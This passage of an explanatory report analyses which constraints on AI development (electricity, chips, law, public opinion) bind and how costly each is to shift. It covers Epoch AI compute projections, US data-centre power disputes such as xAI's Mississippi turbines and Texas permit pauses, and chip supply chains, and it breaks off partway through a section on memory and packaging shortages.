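# Which constraints on AI development are cheap to shift and which are costly

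## What a constraint is and how to measure the cost of shifting it

A constraint on AI development is anything that limits how fast developers can build more capable AI systems, which direction they take, or who can do the work. Some constraints are physical, such as the supply of electricity or of AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models. Others are human, such as laws, the number of people with the right skills, and what a profession considers acceptable. Companies and governments that want faster progress try to loosen these constraints, while people worried about the risks try to tighten them, sometimes only for certain developers. Constraints differ greatly in what it takes to shift them and how long the change lasts.

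### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, developers need data, chips, electricity, researchers and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes the stages of development. Workers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips process this material for weeks or months, and the model learns general patterns from it. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and a great deal of human labour. A chip shortage therefore affects pre-training most, while higher labour costs affect data work and post-training. The computing for one frontier training run costs about $500 million, and the report cites projections of $1 billion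 to $10 billion for the next generation.

Developers must also be legally allowed to build a data centre on a given site, buy chips across a border and copy the text they train on. They need some acceptance from the public, whose opposition can stall a building project or lead to a new law. They also need some from their own profession, whose members can decline to do certain work or to publish it.

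### The binding constraint

At any moment, one of these limits usually determines how fast development can go. This is the binding constraint, and while it holds, easing any other changes little. For example, if a data centre's building takes 18 months, its chips take 12 and its connection to the electricity grid takes 60 (all invented figures), and the three proceed at the same time, the site opens in month 60. Delivering the chips sooner doesn't change that. If the site can instead generate its own electricity after 24 months, it opens three years earlier, and power is still the slowest part, but only six months behind the building.

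| Illustrative case | Building (months) | Chips (months) | Power (months) | Site opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18 | 12 | 60 | Month 60 |
| Faster chips | 18 | 6 | 60 | Month 60 |
| On-site generation | 18 | 12 | 24 | Month 24 |
| Late chips, grid power | 18 | 30 | 60 | Month 60 |
| Late chips, on-site generation | 18 | 30 | 24 | Month 30 |

The same calculation applies to attempts to slow the site down. Delaying the chips by 18 months has no effect while the developer is waiting for a grid connection, but it delays the site by six months once on-site generation has ended that wait. A restriction can look useless for years and then start to matter when someone removes a different constraint.

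A course page at Stanford applies the idea to the whole industry, setting growth in usable computing equal to the lowest of the growth rates for chips, memory, energy and networks. This follows Liebig's law of the minimum, a rule from agriculture that the scarcest nutrient limits the crop. The page puts growth at 15 per cent a year for available power and 45 per cent for chip production. These rates alone do not show which input is the constraint, because a slow-growing input becomes a limit only once any spare supply has been used up.

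Crops also cannot replace one nutrient with another, but AI developers can often get round a scarce or forbidden input by using something else, which is called substitution. A developer short of power in one place can spread a training run over several data centres and pay for the cables between them. A developer short of human writing can use computing to generate synthetic data, meaning training material produced by AI models. Research can substitute for chips through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less computing. Bengio and colleagues report that this progress has cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year.

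### Estimates of what binds at the frontier

In 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to work out which limit the largest training runs would hit first if they kept growing about fourfold a year. Researchers measure a run's size by its training compute, the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For each of four limits, Epoch AI estimated what one developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a run that would allow.

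| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts across a network of US data centres | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | Computing power of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100 chips | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | Equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments) | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | Shortest possible time to process each batch of data | 3e30 to 1e32 |

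Latency is the least familiar of the four constraints. A model's layers have to run in sequence, and training works through the data batch by batch, so a run takes at least the time for one batch multiplied by the number of batches. Larger batches reduce this minimum up to a point, after which they help little.

Epoch AI considered the limits together and judged that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP, some 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by 2030. It expected power to be the first limit reached and chips the next. Yet it called power the "more malleable" of the two, because the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and because the United States had already added a net 250 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity between 2000 and 2010. Time was a bigger obstacle to supplying more power than money was. An H100 with its supporting equipment drew 1,700 watts and cost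 about $30,000. Building and running a gas plant to supply it would add as much as $6,000, or 20 per cent, which Epoch AI expected to rise to 40 per cent by 2030. Developers could build gas and solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines took about ten, and new generators waited an average of five years to join the grid.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, again found that growth could continue through the end of the decade. It projected models trained with 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time, on clusters costing about $200 billion. But it gave a wider range of credible reasons why growth might depart from the trend, with a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation and the automation of AI research as well as shortages of chips or energy.

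Bengio and colleagues also expect no hard limit in energy, chips or data before 2030, and they say uncertain investment is a major reason capabilities are hard to forecast. Their agreement with Epoch AI is weaker confirmation than it looks, because their discussion of chip supply repeats the 2024 study's estimate that a single company may hold 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips.

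Figures from 2026 make money and waiting times look more important as constraints. In a November 2026 update, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, and still thought the trend likely to last through 2030. Chip supply is growing more slowly, with the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter up about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training runs can grow faster than supply only by taking a larger share of it. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of installed capacity. If that share doubled every year, it would reach 40 per cent after four years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) therefore argues that scaling can continue only if the whole buildout accelerates, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

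Larger sites also take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to three years for a very large data centre and four to five for Meta's planned Hyperion cluster. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, which Epoch AI treats as exceptional. Chips also remain scarce. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) reported in June that bottlenecks were growing in memory and packaging, the two steps that Epoch AI identified in 2024 as limiting chip output. The industry as a whole probably has no single binding constraint, since one company may be waiting for a grid connection while another is waiting for chips.

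### Five questions about any constraint

Knowing which constraint binds leaves open whether anyone can move it. Five questions make it possible to compare constraints as unlike as a power line and a professional taboo:

- How long did the change take?
- What did it cost?
- Who had to agree?
- How easily could someone undo it?
- What did people use instead?

The time needed to shift a constraint runs from the decision to the effect. The cost includes money, political effort and whatever benefits people give up. Shifts also differ in how many actors must agree to them. *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) gives a rough list of levers, which it describes as underdeveloped. The US government's levers include a moratorium, export controls, liability law and visa policy, while companies' levers include pausing, coordinating with one another and withholding publication. Some of these need only one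 actor. For example, a company can pause by itself, though it may be unwilling to unless its rivals do the same. *Slowing AI* also suggests that government action often depends more on officials than on politicians, which would make some changes easier than they appear from outside.

Another idea on the list is to buy up computing power so that its price rises for everyone else. The five answers for this idea are mixed. The purchase needs only the seller's consent and takes effect quickly. But it is expensive, its effect ends when the buyer stops paying, and the higher price gives manufacturers a reason to expand.

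How easy a constraint is to shift and how long the shift lasts are separate questions. An agency that can impose a rule in a week can withdraw it just as quickly. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to Bengio and colleagues, but its owner then has a strong reason to keep it running.

### Loosening and tightening at different prices

The cost of shifting a constraint also depends on the direction. A government can restrict chip sales with a single rule, but increasing supply means building factories that few companies know how to run. Electricity is similar. When Amazon sought 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centres, two utilities challenged the deal and tried to hold it at 300 megawatts, according to a 2024 Epoch AI study. With physical inputs, one objector can often block what many parties must cooperate to build, so tightening a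 constraint tends to cost less than loosening it.

Knowledge is usually easier to spread than to contain. In an afternoon, a company can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, and nobody can then recall the copies. A method stays secret only if everyone who knows it keeps quiet. Even when a model's parameters stay private, some of its abilities can spread through distillation, in which developers train a second model on the first one's outputs. Bengio and colleagues note that distillation can speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, although it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

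### Calculating durable leverage

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) combines durability and effect by factoring the value of any state of affairs into its significance (its average value per unit of time) and its persistence (how long it lasts). Contingency concerns how much of that value depends on a particular decision, given what would have happened otherwise.

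*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) explains significance, persistence and contingency using a city's budget. Flu vaccines and snow sculptures both matter for one winter, but the vaccines probably matter more, so they have greater significance. Stone sculptures have greater persistence than snow ones. Contingency depends on what share of the time in the new state people could have expected anyway. If a reform was next in line, a campaign for it only brings it forward a little. The same campaign for a reform further down the queue may bring it forward by more years.

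Those gained years are what an effort can take credit for, and they give a simple measure of durable leverage, a large and lasting effect for the effort spent:

durable leverage = yearly effect × extra years in force ÷ cost

Extra years are the years in force minus the years that would have happened anyway. The figures below are invented and use arbitrary units of effect and cost.

| Measure | Yearly effect | Years in force | Expected anyway | Extra years | Cost | Durable leverage |
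|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency order | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Popular law | 6 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Obscure technical standard | 3 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

The popular law ranks last even though it stays in force longest, because legislators would have passed it five years later without the campaign. Hardly anyone else was going to push for the technical standard, so it ranks first despite having the smallest yearly effect. A small change can alter this ranking, though. If the agency order stays in force one more year, its extra years double, its score rises to 20 and it moves to the top.

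In practice, a measure's yearly effect is rarely constant. Suppose a law caps training compute at a fixed number of FLOP while better methods make each calculation three times as productive every year, the central estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite. After three years, a developer under the cap could do what once took 27 times as much compute, or between 8 and 216 times as much across their full range of two- to sixfold yearly progress. The law would still be in force but would have lost much of its effect. A measure that restricts something other than the binding constraint may have no yearly effect at all, however long it lasts.

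A small chance that a rule lasts a very long time can dominate the estimate. A 2 per cent chance that it lasts 200 years adds four expected years, and Jakob points out that good evidence about such outliers is hard to get. There is also no agreed way to convert between dollars, months and political favours in the cost term. The calculation is most useful for comparing measures of a similar kind, and for finding which assumption a ranking depends on.

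### The Collingridge dilemma

All of this assumes that the measure does good, which is hardest to know early on. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the classic statement of this problem, published in 1980 by David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology. While a technology is young, society can still steer it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist changes to it. The cost of shifting a constraint therefore rises during the same years in which people learn which shift they want.

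Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI along the same lines. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Collingridge advised keeping options open and favouring decisions that people can correct, for instance by relying on many small production units instead of a few huge ones. This advice is in tension with durable leverage, because making a rule impossible to repeal increases both its value if it is right and the damage it does if it is wrong. Early in a technology's life, there is a good case for making the power to act durable (for example, through a regulator with staff and access to information) while leaving the particular rules easy to revise.

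*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that the dilemma is real but not disabling. Regulators often started late but then caught up. For example, as controls tightened, estimated yearly deaths in the United States from coal-fired electricity fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010. Control worked best where harm came by a familiar route, such as a known pollutant, or where engineers had built precautions into the equipment and its operation, as in civil aviation. It worked less well for "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI seems to belong in that group, so the success with pollution may not carry over.

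### What historical cases can show

A past case can prove that a change is possible and show roughly how long it took and whose consent mattered. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of knowledge secret by default after the Second World War and gave the US government a monopoly on fissionable material, which effectively shut private companies out of nuclear power. Congress amended several of the provisions in 1954. So a state can close off a field of technology by law and begin to reopen it within a decade. But one case can't show how often such attempts succeed, and few governments since have faced anything like the conditions of the early Cold War.

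Selection bias is the more general problem. People remember and write about dramatic successes and disasters, while proposals that failed in committee and rules that worked quietly for thirty years leave little record. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, pollution and the car. The longer record gave a milder result.

The choice of historical comparison can determine in advance what a forecast of AI progress concludes. Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030, each with a historical precedent. Progress might stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960; slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did; continue, as the doubling of computing power on chips did; or accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. Someone could argue for any of the four by accurately describing the matching precedent.

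Measuring contingency also requires a comparison that historical cases lack, because nobody can observe the same country in the same years without the law. Close referendums come nearest to providing it, since measures that barely passed should otherwise be much like those that barely failed.

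## Electricity for large data centres in the United States

The largest data centres under construction will each draw at least one gigawatt (GW) of electricity, enough for roughly 750,000 American homes. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* that developers typically want the power within two years. The grid can rarely supply it that quickly. Epoch AI nevertheless called power a malleable constraint, and xAI's second data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, illustrates this.

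### How xAI powered Colossus 2

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, did not wait for the grid to supply the site, called Colossus 2. It set up its own gas plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no air permit, because each one sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI installed them between August and December, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. By April 2026 the plant had at least 27 turbines, which could generate at least 495 megawatts (MW), about half a gigawatt. Those figures come from the complaint of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation that is suing xAI over the plant.

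The large grid connection may come later. On 29 November 2026 Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was getting almost 1 GW more from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, through a 500,000-volt link. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) points out that TVA has not specified a capacity, date or line, and that the last approval on record was for more than 100 MW. xAI got half a gigawatt from trailers in about five months, but almost a year later the larger grid supply had only been announced.

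### Waiting for the grid

A site that relies on the grid needs a chain of equipment, most of which belongs to other companies. A power plant generates electricity, and a transformer raises its voltage so that transmission lines can carry it long distances with little loss. Near the site, another transformer lowers the voltage, and switchgear routes the power and isolates faults. Before a new plant or large customer connects, the grid operator studies how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) describes a first-come, first-served queue for these studies, which can leave a valuable project stuck behind a less important one.

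The table combines the waits from Osmonbekov, Quartz, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*.

| Step | Current wait |
|---|---|
| Building the data centre | 12 to 18 months |
| New power plant, from connection request to operation | Median of 5 years |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks on average, 3 to 5 years for the biggest |
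| Switchgear | No free slots before 2029 at some suppliers |
| Gas turbine | Order books of about 5 years at some makers |
| High-voltage transmission line | 10 years or more |

Power plants have to wait much longer to connect to the grid than they used to. Gillett gives the median wait as under 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. At PJM, the grid operator for 13 states and Washington, DC, the average time from application to operation rose from under two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025, according to an analysis that Quartz cites. A data centre connects as a customer rather than as a power plant, but it still has to wait for new plants if its region has no spare capacity.

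The queues also consist mostly of projects that will never be built. At the end of 2025, projects totalling more than 2,060 GW were waiting to connect, about twice the combined capacity of all existing US power plants. Of the capacity that developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2019, only 13 per cent was operating by the end of 2024, and they had withdrawn 77 per cent. Equipment orders may also be inflated. GE Vernova's backlog of gas turbines reached 100 GW in early 2026, but analysts told The Next Web that some buyers may be booking the same capacity with several suppliers.

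Large transformers remain scarce even though their prices have risen 77 per cent since 2019. Manufacturers are responding with new factories, such as a Hitachi Energy plant in Virginia that should open in 2028, but few people in the industry expect the shortage to ease before the end of the decade.

### What a gigawatt costs, and what waiting costs

A site drawing 1 GW all year uses 1,000 MW × 8,760 hours, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours (MWh). At $60 per MWh, that costs about $526 million.

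The chips and buildings cost far more. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, will draw 1.2 GW, and Gillett puts its expected cost at well over $40 billion, which is at least $33 billion per gigawatt. If the owner writes off that minimum over five years, a reasonable lifetime for AI chips but a short one for buildings, the yearly cost is $6.7 billion per gigawatt.

| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | Amount |
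|---|---|
| Electricity at $60 per MWh | $0.53 billion |
| Electricity at $120 per MWh | $1.05 billion |
| Chips and buildings, written off over 5 years | $6.7 billion |
| Chips and buildings, written off over 10 years | $3.3 billion |

On the five-year assumption, a finished site that stands idle for a month costs its owner about $556 million, slightly more than the extra cost of paying double for electricity for a year. If expensive on-site power lets the site open a year sooner, the owner gains $6.7 billion worth of use, or about $152 for every MWh consumed over five years of operation. The owner could therefore pay $212 per MWh, three and a half times the assumed market price, and break even.

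This is overstated for a developer that can delay its chip deliveries until the power is ready. Such a developer instead loses revenue and falls behind its competitors, and those losses are harder to estimate. But the gap between the two costs is wide enough that a frontier developer, which is short of time, would build at any plausible electricity price.

### What on-site generation has achieved

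Developers in Texas have rushed to plan "behind-the-meter" plants, which sit on the customer's side of the utility's meter. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the state had issued permits for 24 GW of gas generation at data centres by 18 November 2026. All the gas plants operating in Texas total about 84 GW. Only about 3 GW of the permitted 24 GW was running or under construction, and the rest was waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead.

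Several AI companies have started building before they have the permits they need. South of Dallas, Nexus Data Centers is building a campus for Anthropic that needs 1.6 GW and will have no utility connection. Its one air permit covers about 490 MW. In Shackelford County, the builders of OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus began all ten buildings with a permit for less than half the power they needed. The state later approved 620 gas engines for the campus, with a capacity of 2,582 MW, on 19 November, as Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way*. Near Brownsville, satellite images suggest that SpaceX began installing turbines before it had any permit.

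*'A bend in the trajectory'* (Munis, 2026) reports that Google and Meta had chosen grid power over independent plants, while Oracle relied on on-site gas for its Stargate campuses. A shortage of turbines limits how many developers can follow xAI. One alternative is fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction. SpaceX has applied to run 4 GW of them at a planned $24 billion data centre in Texas (Walton, 2026, *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*).

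This speed has led to pollution and lawsuits. The NAACP says that the Southaven turbines could release about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute heavily to smog, and it wants a court to order pollution controls. Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* describes the Trump administration's attempt to join the case as a plaintiff and end it. The court refused on 19 October 2026. Eleven days later, Judge Debra Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss, ruling that turbines on trailers aren't exempt from air permits as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's assurance did not bind the court.

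The court has not yet reached a final judgment in the case. The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $45 million, less than three days' share of the annual cost of chips and buildings at a gigawatt site. If the court counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum for a year would be $1.2 billion, though an order to switch the turbines off would be more damaging than either penalty.

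### Scarce electricity or slow delivery

Data centres took only about 5 per cent of US grid capacity in 2025, despite years of rapid growth. Since 2000, power supplied to them has grown by 19 per cent a year and US grid capacity by 2 per cent, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden that Arshad (2026) cites in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*. This comparison is less alarming than it sounds because data centres started from a tiny base. The heads of AI companies nonetheless talk as if electricity itself were running out. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy.

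Gillett agrees that electricity is holding the industry back but denies that the country is short of it. On this view, the plants exist or developers are ready to build them, but the connection process fails. Fixing a shortage of generation would take years of construction, while changing the connection rules could free existing capacity.

A grid has to meet peak demand in summer, so part of its capacity is unused for most of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand during the few peak hours, or to cover them with batteries or generators, can use existing power plants and lines the rest of the time. On the earlier assumptions, a 1 GW site that shuts down completely for 1 per cent of the year, about 88 hours, loses $67 million worth of use from its chips and buildings, compared with $6.7 billion if it waits a year for an uninterrupted supply.

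Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that utilities already offer provisional connections that they can interrupt when the grid is strained. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, the engineer Savalia (2026) expects customers ready to be flexible to get power faster. Martucci (2026) reports in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* that some developers are becoming more willing to be flexible, though shortages of skilled labour and equipment are also delaying them.

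Flexibility can't replace a missing transformer, and it helps less as more large customers compete for the same off-peak capacity. PJM's independent market monitor blames data centre growth for a tight balance of supply and demand and for high prices in the market that pays power plants to be available. Both are consistent with a real shortage at peak times. The body that monitors the reliability of the North American grid expects summer peak demand to rise by more than 224 GW in ten years, and Gramlich attributes about half of the growth in demand to things other than data centres, such as electric vehicles and heating.

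Demand forecasts may also be too high. The US pipeline of data centres came to 241 GW at the end of 2025, but the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found only a third of the projects under active development and expected that many of the others would never open. Gillett's diagnosis fits the sites that companies are building in 2026 better than it fits the whole pipeline. xAI and others found power quickly once they stopped waiting for the grid. However, Howden calculated that data centres would need about 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 just to hold their share of grid capacity steady, and turbine makers could not easily supply that on top of their existing orders.

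Neither problem has stopped the industry so far. According to Axios, the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late, but it also counted record additions in 2025 and only nine cancellations. Developers who had secured power and equipment early were still opening sites quickly.

### Who pays, and why voters object

On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Arshad. Local measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so the result overstates national opposition. A survey that summer by the Annenberg Public Policy Center is a better guide to national opinion. It found that 61 per cent of adults, and 70 per cent of those under 30, opposed new data centres in their area.

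Electricity bills are a large part of the voters' complaint, and their concern is reasonable. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University estimated, in a *Nature Energy* study that Arshad describes, that data centres raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20 per cent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17 per cent around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale prices make up 30 to 50 per cent of a household bill, so a 20 per cent rise would add 6 to 10 per cent to bills if suppliers passed it on in full. Feng and You found that the burden fell most heavily on poorer and rural households.

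They also estimated that the growth of data centres led to infrastructure costs of $8.25 billion across four grids in 2025, of which the data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38 per cent. Everyone else paid the remaining $5.13 billion, which is a lot for households but about an eighth of the minimum cost of the Abilene campus. The industry could have paid the entire bill without much effect on its plans, so cost-sharing is one of the cheaper concessions it could offer.

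Some states now require developers to supply their own power, and Arshad names Delaware as one of them. Such a rule protects other customers from part of the cost. It slows down developers that have no turbines on order but barely affects those that already planned to generate on site. It may also keep bills lower while making local air dirtier.

### How fast each authority can act

Texas quickly tightened its limits on new data centres in 2026. In August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre trying to join the grid and paused new connections while it ran. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop approving permits. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the regulator learned on 13 November that it could resume approvals, so the permit pause lasted less than eight weeks.

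Texas's pause on data centre permits was also incomplete. Two campaign groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott’s Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The regulator said it had suspended the permits, then shut down its automated filing system and required applicants to file on paper.

Abbott had meanwhile lost his bid for re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an "immediate moratorium" until the legislature passed protections for residents. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) lists some of the conditions she wants, including skilled union labour and an end to non-disclosure agreements. She takes office on 19 January 2027, eleven weeks after the election. In the first week after permits resumed, Texas approved about 5 GW of on-site gas, and Thomas estimates that another 4 to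 8 GW could follow before then. The promise of a long pause gave developers a deadline for obtaining permits, and Hinojosa has acknowledged that she cannot stop data centres that already have them.

Federal action is slower. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, to speed up connections for large users. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to the law firm Bracewell (2026). In June 2026 it gave six regional grid operators 60 days to justify their rules or propose better ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026). *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*, from the law firm Foley, notes that the orders themselves changed no rules. Analysts told Bloomberg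 Law that this restraint protected FERC, for now, from lawsuits over how far its authority reaches.

The proposals arrived in November, 13 months after Wright's letter. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review. A smaller reform can go faster. FERC approved one set of connection rules for large users in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States, in January 2026 and another, for conditional connections, in June, according to the Troutman Energy Report.

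| Authority | What it can change | Pace in recent cases | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities and grid operators | Connection terms, equipment orders, new lines | One year for PJM's proposed review, ten or more for a major line | Equipment and regulators' consent |
| FERC | Rules of six regional grid operators | 13 months from letter to proposals | States' authority over local customers |
| Texas governor | Permits and grid approvals | Pause by letter, lifted within eight weeks | Existing permits stand |
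| Towns | Local consent for a site | One election day | Developers can go elsewhere |
| Courts | Enforcement of pollution law | About six months to get past xAI's motion to dismiss | Final judgment can take years |

As with other physical inputs, tightening limits on electricity is quicker than loosening them, but a governor's letter is also far easier to undo than a finished power line.

### Whether blocking sites makes AI safer

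Most people who vote against a data centre are worried about their bills, water and air. A developer can meet these objections without changing the AI systems inside, and may get its permit if it pays its share and cleans up its exhaust. Anyone who hopes local opposition will slow dangerous AI is therefore relying on people who mostly have other aims.

A blocked project can also move. After the Texas election, the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said its members would keep building, and President Trump said he would work with states that wanted the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026). On-site generation makes moving easier because a developer with its own turbines depends more on a gas supply and a willing county than on a place in the queue for a grid connection.

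A pause in a single state would have a modest effect, even if no projects moved to other states. Bickerton reports that about a quarter of the planned US build-out of AI infrastructure is in Texas. If a pause delayed all of it by a year, the average delay across the country would be three months. Projects with permits would continue, as would research into methods that need less computing. Several large states acting together would have more effect. Such action is plausible, since Sightline tracked more than ten new proposals for state moratoria in a single month of 2026, including in New York, Michigan and Virginia.

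Delay improves safety only if it slows the companies training frontier models and someone uses the extra time, for example to test those models or pass a law. A general moratorium on data centres is a poor way to slow those companies. It treats a hospital's servers and a frontier training cluster alike unless legislators distinguish them by size or use. It also favours companies that secured their sites early, which are often the largest AI developers. Blocking sites is probably a weak safety measure if one town does it alone, but moderately useful if many states do it at once and have a plan for the extra time.

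### Attaching safety conditions to a connection

A state could supply power on condition that a site's users meet safety requirements, instead of refusing it. Texas has already used grid access as a bargaining tool for other purposes. In August Governor Abbott warned that projects could lose access if they failed to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). By 5 November the state's grid operator had received responses from 93 per cent of 465 projects. With the same threat, a state might require a site's owner to name the AI developers using the site, report very large training runs, or admit outside inspectors.

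Disclosure is easier to require than proper testing, because electricity regulators know about prices and reliability and would need another agency to judge whether a developer had tested a model properly. They would also need legal authority. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan to cut off large users that had not arranged matching new generation, partly because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). A grid operator that imposed special terms on AI companies could expect both objections, while a state legislature would have a stronger legal position.

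Conditions on grid connections would also miss sites like Anthropic's campus south of Dallas, which will never join the grid. A state could cover those sites by attaching the condition to an air permit or a building permit. Whichever document it uses, the state has the most bargaining power before construction finishes, when the developer has billions of dollars of chips waiting. To keep the condition working after that, the state needs a continuing hold on the site, such as a permit that must be renewed or an interruptible supply contract. The protection that lets permitted gas plants keep running under a hostile governor would then also help keep the safety condition in place if a later governor is friendly to the developer.

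## Building the capacity to make advanced chips

A shortage of advanced chips is much harder to work around than a shortage of grid electricity. xAI worked around grid delays within months, but a chip factory takes years to build, and only one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

### From design to finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but leave the manufacturing to a foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan. Its fabrication plants, or fabs, build circuits layer by layer on thin silicon discs called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. After dozens of rounds, the fab has a wafer full of identical chips, called dies. Names such as 7 nm and 3 nm (nanometres) refer to generations of this process, and newer generations have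 smaller numbers.

Finer circuits need light of a shorter wavelength. Fabs long relied on deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and they now use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced chips. A laser produces EUV light by hitting 50,000 droplets of tin a second, turning them into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with nearly flawless mirrors. One machine cost about $350 million in 2023, according to VerWey (2024) in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. Each machine contains 100,000 parts from 5,000 suppliers, and ASML, the Dutch company that sells it, reportedly makes only 15 per cent of it in-house.

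A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked to deliver data quickly. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the memory stacks and the logic die, which does the calculating, so these chips need advanced packaging. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, places the logic die beside the memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

| Step | Who controls it |
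|---|---|
| Design | Mainly Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
| EUV machines | ASML alone, with mirrors from Zeiss of Germany |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, with the vast majority of 3 nm and 5 nm capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, Micron of the United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with nearly all CoWoS capacity |

### Shortages of packaging and memory

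In 2025 the four big chip designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM memory supply by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. They could therefore get more logic dies by outbidding phone makers. They had hardly anyone left to outbid for packaging and memory, so supply could grow only as fast as new factories opened.

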